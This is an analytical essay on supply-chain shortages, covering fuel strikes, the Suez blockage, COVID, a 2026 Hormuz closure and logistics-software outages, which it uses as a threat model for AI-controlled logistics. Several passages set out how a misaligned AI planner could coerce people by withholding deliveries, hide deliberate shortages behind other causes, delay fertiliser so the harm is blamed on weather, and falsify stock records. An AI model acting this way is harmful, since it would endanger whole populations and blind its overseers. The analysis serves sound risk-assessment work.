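Some medical supplies spoil before a large stock could be used up. Insulin needs refrigeration for long storage, though most kinds last about four weeks at room temperature. Donated red blood cells keep for about five weeks in the cold, and platelets, which help blood to clot, keep for about a week. Hospitals can hardly stockpile technetium-99m, a radioactive substance used in scans, because half of it decays every six hours, leaving only a sixteenth after a day. For products like these, a missed delivery leads to cancelled treatment within days or hours, however well the hospital planned.

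### Duties to hold stock

The strictest international rule covers oil. Members of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which industrialised countries founded in 1974, must hold the equivalent of 90 days of net imports. Britain exceeded this with 11.2 million tonnes in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 3* (2026). Ninety days of net imports can be much less than 90 days of use, because a country that produces two thirds of the oil it uses can meet the rule with enough for 30 days. The European Union's rule is 90 days of net imports or 61 days of consumption.

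Britain requires companies to hold its emergency oil stocks. The IEA's *United Kingdom's legislation on oil security* puts the requirement at 67.5 days of consumption, with at least 22 of those days in finished products. A minister told Parliament in July 2026 that the government owns no separate reserve of petrol or diesel (UK Parliament, 2026). Companies keep much of their stock at refineries and import terminals, so it would not reach customers if road tankers stopped. Emergency reserves exist for disruptions to production and shipping, rather than to domestic delivery. When the Iran war caused such a disruption, IEA members had over 1.2 billion barrels in emergency stocks and agreed to release 400 million.

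A few countries extend such duties to food and medicine. Switzerland makes companies that import or first sell certain basic foods, fuels and essential medicines hold compulsory stocks, usually enough to meet normal demand for about three to four months. Finland keeps several months' supply of grain in a national reserve. A 2008 Finnish law required drug manufacturers, importers and health services to hold enough for three, six or ten months of normal use, depending on the medicine. If deliveries stopped, hospitals could still use their own stocks but not those held by importers.

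The European Union has begun to coordinate national efforts. In March 2025 the European Commission urged households to keep 72 hours of supplies and proposed a law to secure critical medicines. In July 2025 it published a stockpiling strategy. One difficulty is that a large national reserve of a scarce medicine can leave less for neighbouring countries.

Larger stocks cost money every day and are rarely needed, so governments tend to add them after a scare. In July 2028, New Zealand will start requiring large importers to hold 28 days' worth of diesel, up from 21, according to the IEA's *Fuel Industry (Diesel Resilience) Amendment Regulations 2025* (2026). Medicines that Britain stockpiled in case Brexit disrupted supplies proved useful in the pandemic, according to a report covered by Asian Trader.

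When the problem is dispatching goods, the power to direct lorries may matter more than the size of a reserve. The National Audit Office found that Britain's food ministry could not order companies to act in an emergency, and that food companies had not seen its plan for responding to disruptions. Norway's government has more power to make businesses take part.

### Britain, September 2000

British farmers and hauliers began their protest over the price of fuel, about three quarters of which was tax. On Thursday 7 September 2000 around 200 of them met at a livestock market in North Wales and voted to blockade the Stanlow oil refinery, according to Doherty, Paterson and colleagues, in *Explaining the Fuel Protests*. They set off without knowing which gate to block. Continuity Forum's *Fuel Crisis Report* and its second part give the order of events:

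| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 September | Protesters blockade Stanlow |
| 8 September | Blockades spread to more refineries |
| 9 September | People across the country start panic buying fuel |
| 10 September | Protests close Britain's largest oil terminal, and long queues form at filling stations |
| 12 September | Protesters have blocked six of Britain's eight refineries, and about half of filling stations are shut |
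| 13 September | The health service goes on red alert, some shops have no bread or milk, and supermarkets ration food |
| 14 September | The Stanlow blockade ends |
| 15 September | The first deliveries reach some stations, while about 90 per cent of stations are empty |
| 16 September | Motorists hear that they may wait up to two weeks for petrol |

Other sources roughly confirm the dates, although Commercial Motor's *Time line* puts the Stanlow blockade on 8 September. According to the company-by-company figures in the Independent's *Protesters give Blair 60 day ultimatum*, about 4,920 of the 5,500 stations run by Total, Shell, BP and Texaco (89 per cent) were dry or closed.

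The refineries and depots still had fuel, but deliveries stopped, mainly because tanker drivers were reluctant to cross the picket lines. Doherty and colleagues found that there were few real blockades, and at Stanlow the protesters moved their tractors and lorries after six hours. Oil companies and unions reported 183 cases of intimidation, but there were only two arrests.

The figures fit the formula fairly well. A station with four days' worth of petrol and no deliveries would run out in 4 ÷ 1.5 = 2.7 days if customers bought 50 per cent more than usual. Protesters had reached all the major refineries and depots in Wales and in the north and west of England by 9 September, and about half of Britain's stations were shut three days later. The match is loose because stations started with different amounts and some tankers kept running. Motorists could keep going for longer than the stations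 because they had fuel in their tanks. Only 29 per cent of private motorists had to stop driving, whereas McKinnon's model later predicted that half would have to after five days without lorries.

Food lasted longer, partly because many food lorries were still running. The shop chain Spar reported a 300 per cent increase in food sales (k = 4). At that rate, a shop with four days of stock would sell out in one. So the empty shelves on 13 September came largely from panic buying.

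Hospitals ran short of supplies, and also of staff, because doctors and nurses couldn't get fuel to drive to work. Many hospitals cancelled routine operations, and one in Hull ran out of stitches. Pharmacies in Portsmouth reportedly ran low on medicine, and blood stocks were reportedly low in eastern England. But accounts differed on how badly the fuel shortage affected medical deliveries, and the government, which wanted the protests to end, tended to stress the harm.

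In response, the government simplified deliveries by ordering oil companies to supply 298 priority stations and reserving their fuel for essential services. At the Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, union officials persuaded drivers to return on the night of 13 September by promising convoys with two or three drivers in each cab. The Stanlow protesters ended their picket at about the same time, as newspapers that had supported them turned against the disruption. The protesters gave the government 60 days to cut fuel tax by 26p a litre.

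A few thousand protesters stopped most of the country's petrol within a week, but they didn't get the 26p they had demanded. Two months later, in November, the government made a modest concession, cutting the tax on lorries and slightly reducing diesel duty. It also threatened to use the army if the blockades returned. The second protest failed.

### Brazil, May 2018

The Brazilian strike, also over fuel prices, was larger and won more. It began on 21 May 2018, when truckers blocked major roads across the country. By the third day a handful of car plants had stopped because they had no parts and couldn't get vehicles to dealers. The state oil company Petrobras offered to cut diesel prices by 10 per cent for a fortnight, according to Bloomberg News' *Trucker Strike Strangles Brazil for Fourth Day on Fuel Price* (2018), but the truckers refused. On the fourth day sugar mills had no diesel,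 McDonald's was short of buns and shortages had spread nationwide.

By the fifth day, filling stations around the country had run out of fuel. DW reported that São Paulo had declared a state of emergency, shoppers had emptied supermarket shelves in several areas, and fruit and vegetable prices had doubled in others. President Michel Temer authorised the army to clear the trucks from the roads.

On 27 May, the seventh day of the strike, Temer gave in. DW's *Brazil lowers fuel prices as truckers' strike continues* reports that he promised to cut the price of diesel by 0.46 reais a litre, about 12 per cent, for 60 days, and agreed to the truckers' four other demands. The government would pay Petrobras the difference. But nearly 600 roadblocks remained the next day, according to WorldAware's *Brazil* (2018), and some truckers now wanted Temer to resign or the army to intervene in the government.

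Brazil's hospitals suffered more than Britain's had. By the ninth day of the strike, some had no medicines or blood and had cancelled operations and turned patients away, according to the Latin America Bureau's *Brazil* (2018). Menas Associates' *Transport strike stuns Brazil and cripples government and economy*, a consultancy's analysis, also reports a shortage of oxygen and describes millions of people who couldn't cook because bottled gas had run out. Farms lost millions of chickens and pigs for lack of feed, so some food would stay scarce after the roads reopened. The strike lasted ten days, according to Panoramas' *Trucker's Strike Highlights Political Instability in Brazil* (2018).

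In both countries fuel ran short first, within about five days. Bread, milk and fresh produce ran short at around the same time, but neither strike lasted long enough to test stocks of dry food or most medicines. Neither government could use its fuel reserves to relieve the shortages, because it lacked the transport to distribute the fuel.

These strikes are the closest precedent for leverage through logistics, and the strikers used that leverage much as an AI might. The British protesters agreed from the start to let emergency services have fuel, which gave them a say in who went without. In Brazil, concessions didn't end the strike at once because nobody could speak for every trucker. An AI that controlled all dispatching could restore deliveries as soon as people gave in, so its promises might be more credible than the strikers'.

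People would be much better placed if only the software refused to work, because drivers would still be willing to drive. In Britain the tanker drivers stayed off the roads, and in Brazil the truckers blocked the roads themselves. A list of 298 stations is also short enough to hand out on paper.

Even so, the shortages would outlast the stoppage. The British oil industry expected supply to take three weeks to catch up with demand. If every station has to rebuild four days of stock and tankers can carry 20 per cent more than normal daily sales, refilling takes 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 days. Motorists filling empty cars would make it take longer. People who gave in to an AI's demands on the eighth day could still be queuing for petrol on the twenty-eighth, unless the AI supplied their stations first.

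## What Suez, COVID and the Strait of Hormuz showed

The strikes in Britain and Brazil ended within days, so they couldn't show how supply chains cope with months of disruption. The Suez Canal blockage, the COVID-19 pandemic and the Strait of Hormuz closure are natural experiments, events that change part of a system without a researcher arranging it. In 2021, a ship blocked one trade route, the Suez Canal, for six days. The pandemic disrupted demand, factories and ports almost everywhere for about two years. War cut off much of the world's seaborne oil in 2026, and shipping through the strait was still dangerous nine months later.

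### The Ever Given

About 12 per cent of world trade passes through the Suez Canal. On 23 March 2021 the Ever Given, a 400-metre container ship, ran aground and blocked it. Dredgers and tugs freed the ship on 29 March. By then more than 400 other ships were waiting. Shipping analysts estimated that the blockage held up more than $9 billion of goods a day.

That figure measures delay rather than loss, because nearly all the goods arrived later. A voyage from East Asia to northern Europe takes about a month, so a six-day wait made it about a fifth longer. An importer with more than six days of spare stock could keep selling as usual. Syria had less in reserve, and its government rationed fuel, saying the blockage had delayed oil shipments.

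The canal authority cleared the waiting ships by 3 April, but the delay then moved to the ports, where ships arrived in bunches. The time a port needs to catch up is

days to clear the backlog = ships held up ÷ extra ships the port can unload each day

Suppose a port normally receives ten ships a day through the canal and can unload twelve. A six-day blockage would delay 60 ships, and with room for only two extra a day, the port would need 30 days to catch up. If it could unload only eleven a day, it would need 60 days. The closer a port is to capacity, the longer the delays last. Empty containers also got back to Asia late, which delayed the next cargoes.

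### Sailing round Africa

In November 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea. By mid-December the largest container lines were sending their ships round the southern tip of Africa, which adds about ten days to a voyage between Asia and northern Europe. The International Monetary Fund estimated that trade through the Suez Canal in the first two months of 2024 was half what it had been a year earlier, while trade round the tip of Africa was up by about three quarters.

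Some factories with little stock had to stop. Tesla halted most production at its plant near Berlin for two weeks because it lacked parts, and Volvo paused a Belgian plant for three days. The price of shipping a container from Shanghai to Europe roughly tripled in a month. Shoppers noticed little, though some British supermarkets warned that black tea might run short.

A longer route delays goods once and then ties up more ships for as long as they use it. Suppose an importer sells 100 cartons a day and follows the order-up-to rule. If the voyage lengthens from 30 days to 40, its target must cover ten more days of demand, so it orders about 1,000 extra cartons once and then returns to 100 a day. Its supplier sees orders jump, although customers are buying no more than before.

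A shipping line that diverts to a longer route needs more ships for as long as the diversion lasts. If a ship leaves every week and the round trip takes 12 weeks, the service needs 12 ships. Adding ten days each way makes the round trip nearly three weeks longer, so the same service needs 15. The lines had enough ships because they had ordered many during the pandemic, when freight prices were high, and the shipyards were just delivering them. A diversion in 2021, when almost every ship was busy, would probably have caused much worse shortages.

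### COVID and three causes of an empty shelf

In March 2020, shops in many countries ran out of toilet paper, flour and pasta. Empty shelves can result from a real loss of supply, from panic buying or from the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow along the supply chain. Each leaves different traces. When supply is lost, production falls. When customers panic, sales jump well above what people use and fall back later. In a bullwhip, orders rise much faster than sales, and a glut often follows.

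The toilet paper shortage was mostly caused by panic buying. The paper maker Georgia-Pacific estimated that an American household staying at home all day would use about 40 per cent more. A shop that normally sells 100 packs a week would then need 140. If every customer also bought enough for two extra weeks, the shop would need 140 + 280 = 420 packs that week. Stockpiling would account for seven eighths of the increase, without any loss of factory output.

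Flour, by contrast, was short in shops because British millers couldn't pack enough small bags, even with their packing lines running around the clock. They had plenty of flour, but they normally sold only about 4 per cent of it through shops and most of the rest in bulk to bakeries and food manufacturers.

COVID caused a real loss of meat supply in the United States. Outbreaks among workers temporarily closed more than 20 meat plants in April and May 2020, and at the worst point the country was slaughtering about 40 per cent fewer pigs and cattle than a year earlier. Farmers killed pigs they could not sell, and supermarkets limited how much meat each customer could buy. Animals, lorries and shops were all available, but workers had to stay away from one stage of production, the meat plants. Most plants were running close to normal by June.

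The need for protective equipment rose far beyond what was in stock. The American national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, which filter fine particles. Officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year, so the stockpile would have lasted little more than a day. China, which made about half of the world's masks, raised its output from roughly 20 million to more than 110 million a day in February 2020, but it needed most of them itself. Hospitals elsewhere reused masks for months.

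Medicines ran short for several reasons. Intensive care units used far more of the sedatives that patients on ventilators need. India restricted exports of 26 drugs and drug ingredients, including paracetamol. Lupus patients struggled to get hydroxychloroquine after publicity about it as a possible COVID treatment, although factories were making as much of it as before.

The clearest bullwhip effect came later, in the car industry. Carmakers cut their orders for computer chips in spring 2020, expecting sales to collapse, and chip makers gave the capacity to electronics firms. When car sales recovered within months, the carmakers had to wait behind other customers. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the industry made 7.7 million fewer cars in 2021 as a result.

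People stuck at home also spent less on restaurants and travel and more on furniture and appliances. By January 2022, 109 ships were waiting to unload at Los Angeles and Long Beach, the main American ports for Asian goods, and the queue lasted until November. Yet Los Angeles handled a record number of containers in 2021, so goods ran short even while deliveries were unusually high. By mid-2022 some American retailers had too much stock, and the chain Target cancelled orders and cut prices.

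An AI that wanted to hide a deliberate shortage could have blamed any of these causes during those two years. But deliberate withholding should leave a distinct pattern, with goods piling up in warehouses while factories ran normally, shop shelves were empty and customers bought no more than usual. An investigator would have to count the goods by hand, because the software that withheld them would also be keeping the stock records.

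### The closing of the Strait of Hormuz

Most Gulf oil reaches the open sea through the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow passage between Iran and Oman. According to Axios' *International agency announces historic oil release amid Iran war* (2026), about 20 million barrels of oil and oil products passed through it each day, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil. The war that began on 28 February 2026 made the passage so dangerous that most tankers stopped using it. The IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026) puts the average flow from March to May at 2.7 million barrels a day.

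The strait then partly reopened, in stages. The main events of the first eight months were these:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The war begins |
| 11 March | IEA members agree to release 400 million barrels of emergency stocks |
| Early April | North Sea crude oil reaches a record $144 a barrel |
| May | The emergency release reaches 2.5 million barrels a day |
| June | An interim ceasefire lets some Gulf shipments resume |
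| July | Shipping through the strait becomes severely restricted again |
| August | The flow through the strait averages 7.6 million barrels a day |
| September | Diesel passes $200 a barrel, a record |
| October | The flow reaches 11.8 million barrels a day, and world oil stocks rise for the first time since June |

### Why the release rate mattered more than the size

The reserves that IEA members must keep included more than 1.2 billion barrels in government stocks and, Axios reported, another 600 million that companies held under government obligation. Oil flow through the strait had fallen by 20 − 2.7 = 17.3 million barrels a day. Judged by size alone, 1.8 billion barrels would have replaced the whole loss for 104 days.

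What counts from day to day is the release rate:

share of the loss covered = release rate ÷ lost flow

days the release lasts = stock released ÷ release rate

The release reached 2.5 million barrels a day in May, and at that rate 400 million barrels would last 160 days. It replaced only about 14 per cent of the 17.3 million barrels a day that had stopped coming through the strait. A release of 800 million barrels at the same rate would have lasted 320 days without raising that share. Releasing the original 400 million at twice the rate would have replaced 29 per cent, but for only 80 days.

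Some of the oil also took time to start moving. According to an IEA (2026) update, members in Asia and Oceania would release oil immediately, while those in Europe and the Americas would start at the end of March, a month after the war began. A country that ran out of fuel in the second week of March would have got little help from European or American reserves.

The pledged reserves were also mostly crude oil, which was little direct help to a country that had lost its diesel imports. IEA (2026) listed pledges of 426 million barrels, of which 301 million were crude and only 125 million were finished products such as diesel. The United States offered 172 million barrels, all of it crude. About 28 million barrels of the total were extra production, not oil from stocks.

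Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA* reported that the release slowed to 1.5 million barrels a day in June and 750,000 in July. The slowdown doesn't show that countries couldn't pump faster, because Japan and South Korea had found more crude elsewhere and needed less from their reserves, and most of what remained of the release was crude, while the market was short of refined products. Governments reached 2.5 million barrels a day under pressure, but the true maximum may be higher.

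The size of the reserve never limited releases. *IEA members support faster release of reserve oil stocks* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported in October that members still held about 1.1 billion barrels, enough for another 440 days at May's rate. Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer* (2026) reports that members had released 349 million barrels by early November. That is an average of about 1.5 million a day since the agreement in March. Members planned to release another 71 million by the end of February 2027, which would take the total past the original promise.

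The planned release of diesel shows how a small flow can matter. France and Germany will supply nearly all of the 15 million barrels, with 4 to 5 million released in January, or roughly 150,000 a day. That is only about 9 per cent of the 1.7 million barrels a day by which world diesel supply fell in the third quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Global diesel squeeze to drag into 2027, IEA says* (2026). But people had also cut their use, which left a gap between supply and demand of about 100,000 barrels a day. If the gap stays that size, the release could close it, because a reserve only has to cover the shortfall that remains after everyone else has adjusted.

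### What filled the rest of the gap

World oil use didn't fall by anything like 17 million barrels a day. The IEA's figures from different periods allow a rough account of where the rest came from:

| Response | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Lower consumption than a year earlier, April to June | almost 5 |
| Oil taken out of stocks, including emergency stocks, from the start of the war to about May | 3.8 |
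| Extra exports through ports outside the strait, average to August | 2.8 |
| Remainder | about 5.7 |
| **Flow lost from the strait, March to May** | **17.3** |

The rest is mainly higher output elsewhere and oil that would otherwise have gone into storage. The rows are approximate because the periods don't match exactly.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did most of the rerouting. Saudi Arabia sent crude across the country by pipeline to Yanbu, on the Red Sea, and raised the port's exports from 2 million barrels a day to more than 5 million. The Emirates have a pipeline that can carry 1.8 million barrels a day to Fujairah, a port just outside the strait. They also sent tankers along the Omani coast with their tracking signals switched off.

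Producers and refiners elsewhere responded to higher prices. American exports of crude and products reached a record 13.1 million barrels a day in May, nearly a quarter more than a year earlier. Europe had bought most of its imported jet fuel from the Middle East, so its refineries increased production, and exports from West Africa nearly doubled, largely because of Nigeria's Dangote refinery.

China cut its crude imports by 4.6 million barrels a day, or 40 per cent, between February and May, which left more oil for its neighbours. It could do this because it had spent many months filling its storage tanks. The world had 8.2 billion barrels in storage when the war began, after a year in which supply exceeded demand. In Semafor's *Energy will cost more in a ‘low-trust world’* (2026), the head of the IEA, Fatih Birol, credited these stocks, the emergency release, the pipelines and output elsewhere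 for keeping crude prices lower than many had expected. He warned that the measures were temporary.

Stocks were full partly by luck. In February, the IEA had forecast that supply would exceed demand by 3.7 million barrels a day in 2026. The same war would have hurt users sooner in a year of low stocks, and a misaligned AI could wait for such a year to act.

### Who went short, and when

The loss fell mainly on Asia, which before the war received about 80 per cent of the oil and nearly 90 per cent of the liquefied natural gas that passed through the strait. More than 4 billion people live in countries that get over 30 per cent of their oil through it, according to Shafaq News' *IEA* (2026). The effects reached Asia quickly, so Asian members of the IEA released their stocks first. Some Gulf producers also ran short of fuel because the fighting had damaged their facilities.

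Cooking gas was one of the first things households ran short of. According to an IEA analysis reposted by KeyFacts Energy, about 3.4 billion people in developing countries cook mainly with liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), and 30 per cent of seaborne LPG exports passed through the strait in 2025. Those shipments collapsed in March. The emergency stocks were crude and motor fuels, so they were little use to households that had run out of cooking gas. In November the Gulf's exports of LPG and refined products were still at about half their pre-war level.

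Diesel ran short later. Supplies from the Gulf were already down when Ukrainian attacks on Russian refineries cut Russia's exports too. In September, Russia and the Gulf together exported over 60 per cent less diesel than a year earlier. A diesel shortage affects everything else that lorries, tractors and ships carry.

A fertiliser shortage takes longest to reach consumers. The Gulf countries make nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas, and before the war they supplied roughly a third of the world's seaborne trade in urea, the most widely used kind. If a cargo due to leave in March never sails, an Indian rice farmer would miss that urea in June or July and harvest less rice in October or November. Shoppers would notice about eight months after the ship should have left. Stocks of urea and grain soften the loss, and because the last sacks a farmer spreads add the least to the crop, using a fifth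 less fertiliser reduces the harvest by less than a fifth. But part of the effect of 2026's shortfall will probably come only with the harvests of 2027.

This delay matters for leverage because the time to act ends long before the harm appears. A farmer who receives urea a month after the crop needed it can't make up the lost growth. If an AI let fertiliser shipments slip by a few weeks each spring, shops wouldn't run short at the time, and by autumn people could easily blame a poor harvest on the weather.

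Much of the rationing happened through prices. European diesel still cost close to $180 a barrel in November, 77 per cent more than before the war. The world will spend about $1.6 trillion on imported oil and gas in 2026, a quarter more than in 2025. Richer countries could outbid poorer ones, and governments could protect households only as far as their budgets allowed. An AI that controlled deliveries could ration by any rule it chose, whatever customers were willing to pay.

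### The position at the end of 2026

In its report of 13 November, the IEA forecast that oil supply would exceed demand by 1.7 million barrels a day in the last quarter of the year, after previously forecasting a deficit (Lawler, 2026, *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover*). Gulf exports had recovered to 18.4 million barrels a day in October but were still 26 per cent below their pre-war level (Waters, *IEA suggests oil market is straightening out*).

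Part of this recovery came from people using less. WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026) puts demand 3.8 million barrels a day below the previous year's level in the third quarter and 2.7 million below it in the fourth. The agency expects growth to resume only around March 2027. The National (2026) reported that diesel supply was still severely tight.

World oil stocks grew by 52 million barrels in October, but Libnanews' *Oil* (2026) explains that oil at sea grew by 86 million, so stocks on land must have fallen by 34 million. They were at their lowest since at least 2016. TASS's *Global market loses 2.8 billion barrels of oil* (2026), an account of the IEA's annual outlook, reports that the burden is passing to consumers as the buffers run out.

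By November the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of supply. World stocks had fallen by about a sixth of that, 462 million barrels, since the war began. Drawing on stocks gave time to respond, but most of the adjustment came from other producers, other routes, smaller additions to storage and lower use.

Newer figures show the recovery stalling. Ghaddar and Adomaitis reported on 2 December, in *Gulf oil exports edge down in November*, that Gulf exports had averaged 18.4 million barrels a day in the first 25 days of November. That was about a million barrels a day below October, but more than 83 per cent of the pre-war average. The data were preliminary, and they include Oman, so they aren't comparable with the IEA's October figure. Exports of finished fuels were still down by about a third. The International Maritime Organization had confirmed at least 147 incidents that damaged ships, and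 26 deaths.

Far fewer ships are crossing the Strait of Hormuz than before. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) cites about 32 crossings a day with American assistance in late November, compared with 138 vessels of all kinds a day in 2025. The two figures count different traffic, because some ships cross unassisted and unseen, and oil companies give priority to large tankers. Still, they suggest that other cargo has recovered less than crude oil.

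### A lost route and a hostile planner

In all three cases, almost everyone involved was trying to restore supply, and their software served the same goal. Dredgers dug out the Ever Given around the clock. Shipping lines replanned their services round Africa within weeks, British mills switched their packing lines to small bags, and Saudi Arabia more than doubled its exports from Yanbu. If a misaligned AI ran the planning, this effort to restore supply would be the first thing lost.

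The Hormuz figures give a rough idea of how much that effort helped. Flows through the strait fell by 17.3 million barrels a day and consumption fell by almost 5 million, so stocks, rerouting and other producers covered about 70 per cent of the loss. If nobody had organised any of this, the shortfall for users would have been about three and a half times as large. That is an upper estimate, because very high prices would have pushed some people to act regardless of the planning software.

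Of the actors in these cases, Iran and the Houthis come closest to a hostile planner, because they attacked the workarounds as well as the original route. Hindustan Times' *U.S.-Iran Escalation to Delay Oil Flow Recovery Into Next Year, IEA Says* (2026) reports that exports through Yanbu and Fujairah rose from 4.1 million barrels a day in February to 7.8 million in June. Houthi attacks in the Red Sea then cut those exports to 5.5 million in August, erasing more than 60 per cent of the gain.

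Even so, Hamidreza Azizi of the International Crisis Group judged in Daily Sabah's *Hormuz workarounds keep Mideast oil flowing, but risks mount* that the continuing flow of oil had weakened Iran's leverage against the United States. He saw Iran's attacks on shipping as an attempt to regain it. By then about two thirds of the region's oil was crossing the strait under American protection, and the rest was leaving by pipeline. Blocking a route gives the most leverage at the start, before others have found ways around it.

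A hostile AI planner would be harder to get round because it would be inside the supply chain. Tankers cross the Strait of Hormuz at night with their location systems and the crew's phones turned off. This hides them from Iran, but it wouldn't hide them from the system that had assigned their cargo. Such a planner could send a replacement cargo to the wrong port or report stock that didn't exist, and people who relied on its records would be slow to notice. It would also have data on the workarounds people were trying.

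The gap in 2026 also closed because the trouble was in one region, so American producers, Nigerian refiners and Chinese storage managers could help. A correlated defection would remove some of those helpers too, depending on how many used systems that defected. COVID is a closer match in this respect, since it hit most countries at about the same time, and some responded by keeping masks and medicines for themselves.

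In another respect a hostile planner would do less damage than the war did, because ships, roads, refineries and goods would all be intact. Governments and companies are building or considering pipelines to replace the strait, with another 7 million barrels a day of capacity, and the IEA expects them to cost about $40 billion. Getting round a planner wouldn't require building anything, but people would need to know where the goods are, who needs them and which drivers are free, which is hard to find out for a whole country.

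So the shortage might be deeper than in 2026 but much shorter, if people could do the planning themselves. They would still have a backlog to clear, as the ports did after the Ever Given.

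## Outages of logistics software and what staff did

If AI systems stopped planning deliveries, people would have to use manual fallback, which means running an operation by phone, paper and spreadsheet when its software is unavailable or not trusted. Cyberattacks and breakdowns have forced many companies to try this while their goods, vehicles and workers were still available. In most of these cases, criminals broke into the company's systems, and the company switched them off to limit the damage.

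### Albert Heijn, October 2026

On Sunday 11 October 2026 the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize noticed suspicious traffic on its servers and shut down most of its network. The tills at Albert Heijn, its largest Dutch chain, still worked, but the distribution centres could not work out where to send their plentiful stock, according to The Brussels Times' *'A louse in a house'*. Daan Heijnk, who edits the Dutch trade publication Distrifood, told the newspaper that the shops hold no spare stock because everything arrives on the day.

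Warehouse staff sent goods out anyway. Heijnk saw shelves full of bananas with no other fruit, and shops that had received only red peppers. A worker at Utrecht's main station said small deliveries arrived without anyone knowing beforehand what was in them (Dagblad010, *Schappen bij diverse Albert Heijns steeds leger na cyberincident*, 2026). In Bergen op Zoom, staff spread their vegetables over several shelves to make the shop look fuller.

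Deliveries like these make the volume moved a poor measure of how well people are served. Suppose a shop normally gets 40 crates of vegetables a day, each of a different kind. If 20 crates of peppers arrive instead, the shop has half its usual volume but one fortieth of its usual choice. Customers can eat peppers for a few days, but a pharmacy that received 20 crates of the wrong medicine would be no better off than with no delivery.

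The distribution centres restarted quickly. By Wednesday morning Albert Heijn expected all of them to be running within the day, and it had resumed regular deliveries of long-life goods before fresh ones, according to RetailDetail's *Distributiecentra Albert Heijn vandaag weer operationeel*. But one Tilburg shop looked emptier that morning than the day before, and on Thursday reporters still found gaps in fruit, vegetables and dairy (Metro, *Nog lege schappen in Albert Heijn-winkels door Nederland*, 2026). Online shopping took longer to restore. On 19 October the chain hoped to resume home deliveries that Friday, 12 days after the shutdown, according to Transport Online's *Ahold Delhaize doet aangifte na cyberaanval* (2026).

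Ahold Delhaize expects to lose between €200 million and €250 million in sales because of the cyberattack. It puts the damage to operating profit at €75–100 million, before the cost of repairs (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Cyberattack to cost Ahold Delhaize up to €250m in lost sales*). The group's European sales were €9.82 billion in the third quarter, or about €107 million a day (The Brussels Times, 2026, *Cyberattack to cost Ahold Delhaize up to €250 million in lost sales*). The lost sales therefore equal roughly two days of European sales, although some were online orders in the United States.

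### Ten outages compared

The table compares this case with nine earlier ones. Most of the cost figures come from company filings or statements. Companies rarely publish the share of normal volume they kept up, so several of the volume figures are rough. A dash means there is no reliable public figure.

| Case | What failed | Reach | What staff did by hand | Volume kept up | Recovery | Cost to the company | Effect on the public |
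|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, June 2017 | Most office computers and booking systems | 17 of 76 port terminals, bookings worldwide | Took bookings by WhatsApp, email and spreadsheet | About 80% | 10 days for the main rebuild | $250–300m | Late cargo, lorry queues at ports |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Business computers; the company then stopped the pipeline | About 45% of fuel for the US East Coast | Ran some sections manually | About 10% | 5 days to restart | $4.4m ransom, partly recovered, plus repairs | Panic buying, dry filling stations |
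| Coop Sweden, July 2021 | Tills | About 800 shops | Reset tills shop by shop, let some customers pay by app | Almost nothing in closed shops | About a week | – | Closed shops, some in places with few others |
| Southwest Airlines, December 2022 | Crew scheduling | The whole network | Matched crews to flights by phone | About a third at the worst | About 9 days | About $800m in that quarter | 2 million stranded passengers |
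| OneBlood, July 2024 | Software for processing donated blood | More than 250 US hospitals | Labelled blood by hand | – | Over a week | – | Hospitals had to conserve blood |
| Blue Yonder, November 2024 | Hosted warehouse and staffing software | Several large customers, including Morrisons and Starbucks | Used backup processes, recorded hours by hand | Reportedly as low as 60% for some Morrisons goods | Days to weeks, depending on the customer | – | Gaps on some shelves |
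| Marks and Spencer, April 2025 | Stock systems and online orders | About 1,000 British shops | Tracked stock with pen and paper | Most food, no online clothing | 46 days for online orders | About £300m of profit, before insurance | Gaps on shelves, no online orders |
| Co-op, April 2025 | Ordering and stock systems | About 2,300 British food shops | Allocated scarce goods, put remote shops first | – | About 2 weeks to restart ordering | £206m of sales and £80m of profit in the half-year | Empty shelves |
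| United Natural Foods, June 2025 | Ordering and invoicing | More than 50 US warehouses, 30,000 shops | Processed orders through workarounds | About 80% on average | About 3 weeks | $350–400m of sales | Gaps at Whole Foods and other grocers |
| Ahold Delhaize, October 2026 | Dutch and Belgian supply systems, online shops | Several distribution centres | Sent out stock without order data | – | 3 days for warehouses, about 2 weeks for most services | €200–250m of sales | Missing fresh food, no home delivery |

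Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that volumes had dropped by only 20 per cent while staff worked by hand during the outage. A 20 per cent drop for ten days would lower a quarter's volume by about 2 per cent, and Maersk's container volumes that quarter were 2.5 per cent below the previous year's. The comparison is rough, because volumes also change for other reasons.

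United Natural Foods, a wholesaler that supplies Whole Foods, normally sold about $620 million a week, or $1.9 billion over three weeks. It lost an estimated $350 million to $400 million in sales, about a fifth of that total. Much less moved in the first days than an average like this shows.

Colonial said it had delivered about 967,000 barrels in the first four days after the shutdown. The pipeline normally carries about 2.5 million barrels a day, so this was roughly a tenth of its usual flow.

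### How far phones and spreadsheets went

Maersk's staff did well partly because much of the planning was already done. Ships at sea had their routes and the containers on board had destinations, so staff could concentrate on new bookings and on finding containers at the ports. A grocer has much less of this advantage, because plans for fresh food such as lettuce go out of date within days.

A winter storm cancelled thousands of flights just before Christmas and left Southwest Airlines pilots and cabin crew in the wrong cities. The airline's scheduling software could not handle so many changes at once, so schedulers matched crews to aircraft by hand while crew members waited for hours on the phone to report where they were. The chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson, told employees that whenever the schedulers were close to finishing, another disruption undid their work.

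The time they needed was

hours to catch up = broken assignments ÷ (repairs per hour − new breakages per hour)

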